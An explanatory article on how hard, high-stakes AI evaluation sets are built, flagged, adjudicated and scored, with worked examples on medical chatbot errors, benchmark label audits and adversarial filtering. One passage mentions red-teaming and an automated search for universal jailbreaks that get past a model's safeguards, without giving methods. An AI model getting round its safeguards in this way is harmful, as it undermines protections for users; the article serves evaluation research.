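# Hard, High-Stakes Evaluation Sets: How Items Are Selected and Adjudicated, and What Their Scores Mean

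## What a selected and adjudicated evaluation set is

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases that researchers use to measure how well an AI system performs. Each case, or item, has an input, such as an exam question or a conversation with a user, and a reference label, which is the expected answer or verdict. A person or a program scores the system against this label. The set is the main part of a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Raji and colleagues' much-cited definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability.

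The simplest way to build an evaluation set is to draw a random sample of real cases and have experts label them. Because the sample is random, a system's failure rate on it estimates its failure rate on all the cases the sample was drawn from. This works well while systems fail often. Once they get nearly every item right, builders tend to collect items that a model got wrong, that annotators disputed, or that a critic (a person or model assigned to find faults) flagged. Experts then settle the labels with special care, which is called adjudication.

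### Why random samples run short of failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and a hospital pays physicians to check 1,000 randomly chosen answers. The physicians can expect to find about ten wrong answers and confirm that the other 990 or so are right. At five minutes per answer, this takes about 83 hours, or more than eight hours for each wrong answer found.

Ten failures are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. With n labels and a true failure rate p, the observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval around ten failures in 1,000 runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If a new version of the chatbot has a true failure rate of 0.7%, the physicians should expect seven failures instead of ten, but they could easily count eleven and miss the improvement.

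Dividing the standard error by p gives the error relative to the rate, √((1 − p)/(np)), which is close to one over the square root of the number of failures found. To reduce this relative error to 10%, the physicians need to find about 100 failures. That takes more labels when the system fails less often, some 9,900 at a failure rate of 1% and 99,900 at a rate of 0.1%.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small language model to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. Two thousand samples per model typically contained no failures. That result puts an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate, which is compatible with one failure in a thousand and with one in a million, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand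 samples, which was feasible only because a program labelled them. Physicians could not be asked to label that many.

Rare, severe failures matter in practice once enough people use a model, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls them "eventual certainties". A service that gives a million answers a day and fails once in 100,000 answers fails about ten times a day.

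Saturation also makes systems hard to compare. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap, and saturation counts as high when the gap is below about 0.6 standard errors. The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice to treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n, so that 1,000 items count as about 32. The index has five saturation bands, and only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band when the full number of items is used, although their ranking hardly changes.

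Developers have met the same problem in their own safety tests. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. It said the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes, so it built a harder one.

Selecting items suspected of errors lets builders find more failures with the same number of labels. If a critic's flags raise the share of failures among the reviewed answers from 1% to 25%, 1,000 labels yield 250 failures instead of 10. But items no longer have equal chances of entering the evaluation set, as they would in a random sample. An item's chance of entering, called its inclusion probability, now depends on whether someone or something suspected an error in it.

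### From source pool to score

Builders assemble a source pool, collect flags, apply a selection rule, adjudicate the labels, freeze the set and then score systems on it. Projects sometimes merge or repeat these steps. A hypothetical piece of medical advice can go through all of them.

The source pool is the full collection from which the items come. For example, a health service's pool might be 50,000 stored answers from its chatbot. In one conversation, a man mentions that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Several messages later he asks about back pain, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

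A flag marks an item that may contain an error or deserves review. A nurse who reads only the answer passes it, since ibuprofen with food is ordinary advice for a sore back. A critic model given the whole conversation connects the ibuprofen with the other drug mentioned there and flags the answer. Human readers often miss errors, as the nurse did. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. An individual reader caught only about a fifth of the errors recorded in the final reference labels. A critic model caught far more, though it missed some that the readers had found. Users can also supply flags. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) consists of ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

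Besides flags, the builders of a set need a selection rule, which is a stated condition that an item must meet to enter the set. The health service decides to keep every answer on which the critic model and the human reader disagree, and the ibuprofen answer qualifies. Cecil and Freedman used a similar rule, which sent 834 sections of text to adjudication. In 402 of them the human readers had disagreed with one another, and in 389 only the critic model had reported an error. In most of the remaining 43, the researchers had tried to induce an error and no reader had reported one.

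Other rules select items by failure instead of disagreement. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, includes a subset of the 245 items, out of 2,092, on which at least one of seven such graders gave a wrong verdict. The paper notes that selecting items this way skews the subset towards what those seven graders find difficult.

Adjudication turns conflicting judgements into one reference label or a verdict of "uncertain". Suppose two pharmacists read the ibuprofen answer separately. One marks a serious error, while the other considers a single dose tolerable and lets the answer stand. A senior pharmacist checks the product leaflet, notes that the chatbot set no limit on the dose, and rules that the answer contains a serious error. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a senior expert settles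 each disagreement and the people who wrote a standard revisit its wording if disagreement over it persists. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, leaves unresolved cases pending instead of forcing a definite label on them. It also does not use the tested models' scores to choose labels.

Expert labels are still judgements. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed 81% of the time, while pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67%.

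Freezing means fixing the items, labels and grading instructions after any repairs and before anyone scores a system. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of specialist knowledge, about a third of the items were revised at least once before the builders settled on a final 899. Builders who change a set after freezing it should publish a new version, and *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recommends permanent identifiers for items that several versions share. Otherwise a reader may mistake two results on largely the same questions for independent confirmation. The health service ends up with 400 confirmed errors, gives each a number and a written reason for its label, and freezes the set.

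The health service can then use the set to test either a new chatbot or an error detector. To test a chatbot, it supplies the man's conversation without the old answer, and the new reply passes if it steers him away from ibuprofen. To test a detector, it supplies the conversation with the old answer, and the detector passes if it reports the error. The detector test also needs answers in which the adjudicators found no error, because otherwise a detector that reported an error in every answer would get a perfect score.

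### Hard, high-stakes, disputed and faulty items

Selecting items for these sets involves four properties, and an item can have any one of them without the others. People often call such sets "hard", but that word doesn't cover all four.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Systems tend to get the item wrong | A seating puzzle that most models fail, where a wrong answer hurts nobody |
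| High-stakes | A wrong output would cause serious harm, however likely the error is | The maximum daily dose of paracetamol, which almost every model states correctly |
| Disputed | Competent people disagree about the right label | Whether "see a doctor if the cough lasts three weeks" was cautious enough |
| Faulty | The reference label is wrong, the question is unclear, or the grader rejects correct answers | A question about a child's dose with the adult dose as its answer key |

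The ibuprofen answer is high-stakes, and it was disputed for a while. It would be faulty if the senior pharmacist had ruled incorrectly. We can only find out whether it is hard by testing other chatbots on the same conversation.

Hardness also depends on who is answering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that their writers had graded by difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, those grades were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged their own questions, or different questions may be hard for models and for people.

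Some of the literature treats disagreement about the correct answer as part of what makes an item hard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), for example, lists contested ground truth among the four characteristics of hard items. There is some evidence that difficult sets contain more disputed items. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used models to remove the easy examples from existing language tests, and found that human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate share of those that remained. They caution that low agreement among annotators does not show that a label is wrong. But including dispute in the definition of hardness makes scores difficult to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the models lack an ability or that the experts have no settled answer.

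Hard items are easy to confuse with faulty ones because a failure is a mismatch between an output and a reference label, and either can be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 in the "hate" category of OpenAI's difficult safety set, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the apparent regression to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and such translations do not violate its policies.

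The number of flags also does not measure the stakes, so severity needs a separate scale. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* notes that, in exam questions, a raw count gives a rare grammatical clue the same weight as a second correct answer.

### Three uses of the same set

A developer may want an evaluation set to find failures, compare systems, or estimate how often failures occur in use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* makes defining the objective the first step of an evaluation. Following that order makes sense for selected sets because the same set can be excellent for finding failures and very poor for estimating their frequency.

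Selection is an advantage when the goal is to find failures. The health service wants to know how its chatbot goes wrong, and it will learn more from 400 confirmed errors than from thousands of sound answers, even though the 400 are not typical. But such a search cannot show that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Even when they find no risks, the risks may still be high, because flaws often escape detection.

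An evaluation set used to compare two systems must also be fair to both, because the difference in their scores on the same frozen items is supposed to reflect a difference in quality. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. (GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.) These figures are useful for describing cases that had gone badly before, but they would be less useful if the selection had put one model at a disadvantage, which can happen when the items come from one model's failures.

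An evaluation set can be used to estimate how often failures occur in use only if it is linked to a target population, meaning the real-world cases the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. A hard set has no such link unless someone builds it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports results from both a hard set and a sample resembling ordinary traffic. On the hard set, made up of conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, 17.8% of the outputs in the harassment category broke the rules. On the traffic sample, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would do so. The first figure is about 300 times the second. OpenAI calls its traffic estimate experimental and acknowledges that its biases are sometimes significant, but even if the estimate were off by a factor of three, the first figure would still be at least about 100 times the second. In its *GPT-6 Astra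 System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI again warns that error rates on its difficult set do not represent average traffic.

Better statistics do not remove the difficulty. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. For a hard set, the similar questions are other hard questions, so even generalized accuracy does not describe performance on ordinary ones. In the health service's set, the old chatbot's original answers fail on all 400 items because the set was built from its errors. Those 400 errors are 0.8% of the answers in the source pool, and any unflagged errors would make the true rate higher.

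## How critics and models flag items for review

Critics and models flag items to find errors in the source pool, and two rates measure how well this works. Recall is the share of errors in the pool that they flag. Precision is the share of flagged items in which adjudicators confirm an error.

Suppose the health service's 50,000 stored answers contain 500 errors, and 1,600 flags led to the 400 errors it confirmed. Its precision is 400/1,600, or 25%, and its recall is 400/500, or 80%. The health service can work out the precision, because its pharmacists ruled on every flagged answer. It can't work out the recall, because nobody has read the other 48,400 answers with the same care. (The 500 is an assumption. It is possible to estimate this number, but the estimates tend to come out too low.)

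When errors are rare, precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If a fraction π of the items contain errors, and a flagger catches a fraction r of those and flags a fraction f of the sound items, its precision is πr/(πr + (1 − π)f). For the health service, π is 1%, r is 80% and f is about 2.4%. Doubling f would cut precision to 14% and send the pharmacists another 1,200 sound answers. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take 100 hours and find no additional errors.

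Builders use much the same signals to look for a system's wrong answers and for faulty items in an existing benchmark.

### Models that contradict the answer key

If a benchmark already has reference labels, the easiest way to flag items for review is to find those where a model's answer differs from the label. A person then checks which of the two is wrong.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, applied this rule to fifteen older benchmarks, ranging from simple arithmetic to reading comprehension. Many researchers had assumed that the last few errors on such benchmarks came from bad labels. To test this, the team gave questions from each benchmark to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions, and corrected the key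 where only the key was wrong. The remaining errors were model failures. The team calls the revised benchmarks "platinum", meaning that a perfect score is attainable.

A revision of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, removed 27 and corrected three. The models averaged 18.8 errors before the revision and 4.3 after it, so flaws in the benchmark had caused about three quarters of the apparent errors. That proportion varied a lot between benchmarks, and was only 5% for high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

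Inspecting an item after a single wrong answer favours recall over precision, since one model's mistake is enough to send a sound question to a human. Even so, Vendrow and colleagues describe their count of faulty items as a lower bound. A faulty item escapes inspection if every model gives the answer in the key. This can happen when a question has two readings and every model interprets it as the key's writer did, or when models were trained on a published key and reproduce its mistakes.

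Vendrow and colleagues had one outside check on their labels. A hundred of their MMLU questions also appeared in MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts had reviewed questions by hand. The labels differed on only one of these, and Vendrow and colleagues concluded that the MMLU-Redux expert had made a mistake. This is mildly reassuring, but they had removed only two of the 270 questions in their MMLU subset, so there was little for their procedure to miss.

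### Ranking suspect items by who gets them wrong

If a single model's disagreement with the key were enough to flag an item, a hundred models would flag almost everything. It makes more sense to consider which models disagree. If only weak models do, the item is probably just hard, but if the strongest ones do, the key is suspect.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a ranking. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. Here the test-takers were 114 models and the questions were 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The probability that a model matches the key is

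P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b, while a describes how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it.

The success rate on a hard but sound item approaches 1 as models improve, because a strong enough model will get it right. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models choose the correct answer more often and are marked wrong, so the success rate falls as ability rises.

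Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models generally did better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. An item's score is the log-likelihood of its answers under the second fit minus that under the first, averaged over the models. The score was positive for 874 items, meaning their answers look more like those to an item that strong models never "get right".

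Excluding items classed as subjective, precision was 98% among the 100 highest-ranked items and 95% among the top 200. Counting subjective items as hits, it was 81% across all 874 items. Precision was 92.7% in the top half of that list, which implies about 69% in the bottom half.

Land and Bikel attribute much of this fall to items without a single best answer, such as those with duplicate options or near-equivalent responses, which are concentrated towards the end of the ranking. These items can't explain the whole fall, because the 81% already counts subjective items as hits. Scores near the end of the list approach zero, so the two fits explain the answers almost equally well and a few chance responses can decide the sign. There are also sound items on which weak models guess and strong models choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the responses alone are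 not enough to distinguish such an item from one with a wrong key.

Recall was much lower than precision. About 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items were also mislabelled or subjective, so roughly 550 items were missed and 710 caught, a recall of around 56%. All these figures rest on labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, because having people review some 20,000 items was impractical. A mistake common to strong models would therefore count as a successful detection. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but the other models may have the same biases.

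The method also has the same blind spot as the platinum procedure. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items carry no information about how success varies with ability. They separately examined the few that all the models got "wrong". The method would also flag very little if the models on its panel had learned the key. One model, which developers use to score other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the apparently mislabelled items, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had trained on the benchmark's labels.

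An audit like this requires no new model runs if each model's answer to each item is already available, but it needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting how many disagreed with the answer key worked slightly better, at 75%.

### Critic models

A mismatch with the key indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. A critic model can write a specific objection, such as "this patient takes warfarin", which an adjudicator can then check. Critic models can also review long, free-form answers that have no key.

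In early work at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

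Finding a flaw may be easier than producing a correct answer, which is one reason to expect critics to be useful. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers some evidence. In it, GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdicts of eight other models 88–96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 95% agreement despite answering only 16% of the questions correctly. But an agreement rate combines missed errors with false alarms, so if most of the answers are wrong, a critic can score well by rejecting nearly all of them.

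To measure recall properly, researchers need to know how many errors a paper contains, so they plant some. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The team's own system, Skepthical, did best in astrophysics, finding 70.6% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with much longer instructions did best in machine learning, finding 81.1%.

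The errors a critic catches depend partly on what it reads. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of misrepresented citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical was the only system required to open the cited papers. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a reviewer that keeps a running summary of the paper. Compared with plain prompting, this reviewer found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but hardly any more of those in mathematical symbols.

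Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the false positives came mainly from objections to the mathematics. Other tasks show a sharper trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot corrupted legal citations. The models caught almost all the easy ones, but when a citation named the right case and pointed to the wrong passage, recall fell to between 36.5% and 60.6% in court opinions and between 51.5% and 82.7% in lawyers' briefs. The two models with the highest recall did not have the lowest rate of false alarms, and prompts that raised recall further also raised false alarms.

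OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the best critics available now probably catch more errors than these figures suggest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, warns that planted errors can be unnatural and that models tend to confuse important mathematical errors with harmless typos. A critic with good recall can therefore still give adjudicators too many trivial flags to review.

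Critics cost little compared with the time of the experts who must rule on their objections. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them at about four cents each, and Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught 57 at $8.77 each. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were valid.

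### Annotators, users, red-teamers and outside experts

Flagging items by annotator disagreement takes more work than flagging them by a model's objections, because at least two people must read every item. Disagreement is a good way to find vague questions and borderline judgements, but it cannot reveal an error that all the annotators overlook. In Cecil and Freedman's medical chatbot study, annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections with two or more readers, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of those.

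User reports cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and they come from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from user-flagged conversations, which measures whether a new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported. The ­second measure is easier to grade because the complaint shows where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did better still on both measures. It also reported that a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations.

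Users can be wrong about what counts as an error, and OpenAI's descriptions of the test do not explain how it checked users' reports. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Users also can't report errors they don't recognise. The man on warfarin asked about his back because he needed advice, so he is unlikely to flag the ibuprofen answer unless he starts bleeding.

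Red-teamers can find failures that ordinary users would almost never trigger, but only through the kinds of attack they think to try. The search can also take a lot of compute. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many requests.

Outside experts can review every item instead of only the suspicious ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) took this approach for part of CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, because CritPt's evaluation interface did not show which answers a model had got right. Specialists in each subfield checked whether the problems were complete and worked out their own solutions. They found errors in 21 of 56 challenges. Full review can catch a faulty item even when every model's answer matches the key, whereas the platinum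 procedure would miss it. But it needs a specialist for every question, so it is practical for 56 challenges but not for 50,000 chatbot answers.

### Pooling and the items nobody judged

Every signal misses some items that need review, so builders often merge the flags from several sources and adjudicate the combined list. Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has long relied on a similar practice called pooling, best known from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organises.

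TREC's organisers provide a list of search topics and a collection of documents too large to judge in full. Each team submits ranked lists of documents, called runs. The organisers merge the top documents from the runs, often the first 100, into a pool, and assessors judge whether each one is relevant. Documents outside the pool are not judged and count as irrelevant.

This can penalise later systems. Suppose a system returns ten documents for a topic. Four are in the pool and relevant, three are relevant but were never judged, and three are irrelevant. Its true precision is 70%, but it scores 40%. A worse system that returns five known relevant documents and five irrelevant ones would score higher, at 50%. A set of flagged errors can penalise a new error detector in the same way. If the detector finds a real error that none of the original flaggers noticed, the reference label is "no error"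 and the detection counts as a false alarm.

Researchers have tested how much this matters by treating a participating system as if it were new. Justin Zobel removed the relevant documents that only one run had found, then rescored that run. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), he found that a collection's quality depends on the pool's depth and the runs' diversity, but that the TREC collections of the time treated unjudged runs fairly. A similar test on the TREC-8 collection barely changed the scores of automatic systems, probably because runs with human searchers had found so many of the relevant documents.

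Later checks were also mostly favourable. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) used 58 TREC-8 systems that had not contributed to the pool and found no specific bias against them. The 2022 paper found that TREC-8 also scored modern neural systems fairly, more than two decades after its construction. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) tested a 2022 collection of documents in several languages by comparing the ranking of runs before and after removing each run's own contributions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was close to 0.99. The organisers also removed whole teams at a time. This is a harsher test because a team's runs tend to be similar, so when only one is removed, the others can still contribute many of the same documents.

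Some collections do less well. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) removed the unique contributions of whole families of retrieval models. This reversed the order of eight pairs of systems on one dataset, ten on another, one on a third and none on a fourth. Results were worst where the families had found different documents. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes that pools that are too small for their collection can also favour systems that retrieve documents containing the words of the topic's title.

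How unjudged documents are distributed across systems matters more than how many there are. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a comparison of two systems may be sound even if half of each system's results are unjudged, but a large difference between their unjudged proportions is a warning sign. The most direct remedy is to judge the documents a new system adds, which removed all 19 reversals in the 2026 study. For a set of flagged errors, this would mean adjudicating a new detector's unexpected reports before counting them as false alarms.

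These tests can simulate a new system only by leaving out an existing one, so they miss relevant documents that none of the available systems would retrieve. The 2022 paper calls these documents "unknown unknowns."

### Estimating what every flagger missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many errors an evaluation set contains. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the population.

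Suppose one flagger finds n₁ confirmed errors and another finds n₂, with m in common. If the two work independently, the second should find the same share of the first one's errors as of all N errors, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. The estimated total is N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose the health service's 400 confirmed errors came from two critics. One found 300 and the other 250, including 150 that both found. The estimated total is 300 × 250/150 = 500 errors, leaving about 100 that neither critic found. The health service might estimate a recall of 400/500, or 80%, this way without reading the unflagged answers.

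The formula relies on the two critics' findings being independent. This is its weak point, because some errors are easier to notice than others, and two critics will tend to find the same easy ones even if they work separately. Imagine 600 errors, 300 obvious and 300 subtle. Each critic independently catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then finds 270 + 30 = 300 errors, and both find the same 243 + 3 = 246. The formula gives an estimated total of 300 × 300/246, or about 366 errors. Together the critics have found 354, so the estimate implies that they missed about 12, when they actually missed 246.

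Shared training data can increase the overlap further, and errors that neither critic can detect don't affect the estimate. The formula can also overestimate the total. If one critic checks only citations and the other checks only arithmetic, they would find few of the same errors, and the estimate would be too high.

Litvak planted 100 errors, so a capture-recapture estimate can be checked against a known total. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, Refine.ink caught 57, and all the systems combined caught 93. The models and Refine.ink must therefore have had at least 91 + 57 − 93 = 55 errors in common, which puts the estimate at no more than 91 × 57/55, or 94.3. That implies at most one or two undiscovered errors, but there were seven. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. One paper had lost its statement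 that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

Three repetitions with the same model turned up no additional errors. Litvak considers another correction, measuring recall separately for each type of error and scaling up the number found accordingly. If critics catch 10% of some type, each one they find would count as ten. But this fails for types they never catch, because there is nothing to scale up.

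## Selecting hard items by model failure, and the effect on comparisons

If the items in a source pool already have labels, a builder can make a hard set without a critic by running a model on the pool and keeping the items it gets wrong. The model whose failures or predictions decide which items stay is called the selector model.

Selecting items that a model fails takes little effort and reliably lowers scores. But the resulting set also reflects that model's weaknesses and its chance results on a single run, and both can distort comparisons between models.

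### Filtering out the easy items

The best-known filtering algorithm is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a test of commonsense reasoning. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase.

The team suspected that models were answering such questions by using accidental patterns in how people write them. In one example, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can match "exciting" with "loved" without understanding the sentence. People find it hard to spot every pattern of this kind, so AFLite looks for them automatically:

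1. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of their 53,000 validated questions. They used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, then had it predict the answers to the rest. They did this 64 times with different random splits.
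3. They gave each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, skipping any that scored below 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until a round removed fewer than 500 or fewer than 10,000 were left.

This left 12,282 questions. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later defined the goal more formally as finding the subset of a given size on which the best such classifier does worst. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates this by removing the most predictable items one slice at a time.

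Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a natural language inference test in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance stayed high. The filter kept only a third of the training data, yet a model trained on that third did better on HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts, than one trained on all of it. This suggests that AFLite does remove shortcuts. But the embeddings come from a capable model already trained on the task, so an item can also be predictable because the model can do the task, and AFLite removes those items too.

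### Writing items against a live model

Filtering can only choose among existing items. The alternative is to have people write new items while a model tries to answer them.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build ANLI, a harder test of natural language inference. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit. The model then predicted a label. If the prediction matched the target, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it didn't match, two other people checked the sentence, and a third broke any tie. The test sets contain only model failures that passed this check.

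After each round, the team trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started again. Confirmed failures fell from 18% of the sentences in the first round to 8–9% in the next two, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) did the same for reading comprehension. Writers asked a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and the model failed if its answer shared too few words with theirs. The team built three sets, now known as AdversarialQA, one against each of three successively stronger models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Writers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44%. The questions also became somewhat harder for people, who exactly matched the writer's answer 62.6% of the time on the BiDAF test set and 58.7% on the RoBERTa one.

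A writer who gets instant feedback from a model can discover kinds of question that no existing collection contains, but also learns how that one model tends to respond. The model that gave writers feedback for the first ANLI test set scores exactly 0% on it, as the design guarantees.

### Keeping what one or several models fail

Most builders now run existing models on a pool of candidate items and keep the items the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Builders have to decide how many models to use as selectors and how many of them must fail an item. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the study of models that grade answers, kept an item if at least one of seven graders was wrong.

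### What filtering does to a ranking

Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough study of whether selection affects all models equally. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the selector for AFLite on four existing tests, two of natural language inference and two of commonsense reasoning, then scored all 18 on the remaining items. They modified AFLite to train its weak classifiers on separate training data instead of the test items.

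Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger selectors made them harder than weaker ones did. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest selector, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the items.

The models' ranking was much less stable. It changed with the selector, most of all on the two inference tests with strong selectors. On the commonsense tests, models that scored better on the full set still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

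Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of this instability. Adversarially filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or the instability may be mostly noise, because a strong selector leaves items so difficult that every model is close to guessing. Scores then fall within a narrow range, and a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. As a rough illustration, a score of 40% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If 18 models are spread over ten points, adjacent models are only about 0.6 points apart on average, which is less than half that error.

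Noise is a good explanation for much of the reshuffling, but it can't easily explain why the models used to filter items fell in rank. A model tested on items filtered with the same pretrained model usually ranked several places lower than on the full test. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Under pure noise, models in the middle of the ranking should have risen about as often as they fell.

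The items left by the strongest selecting models were also the most disputed. Five people had labelled each item in the two inference tests, and their agreement on the surviving items fell almost steadily as the selecting model got stronger. Agreement was high on the items AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the selecting. When annotators split three to two on an item, a model marked wrong may have chosen the minority's label. A comparison of strong models on such a set depends heavily on these disputed items.

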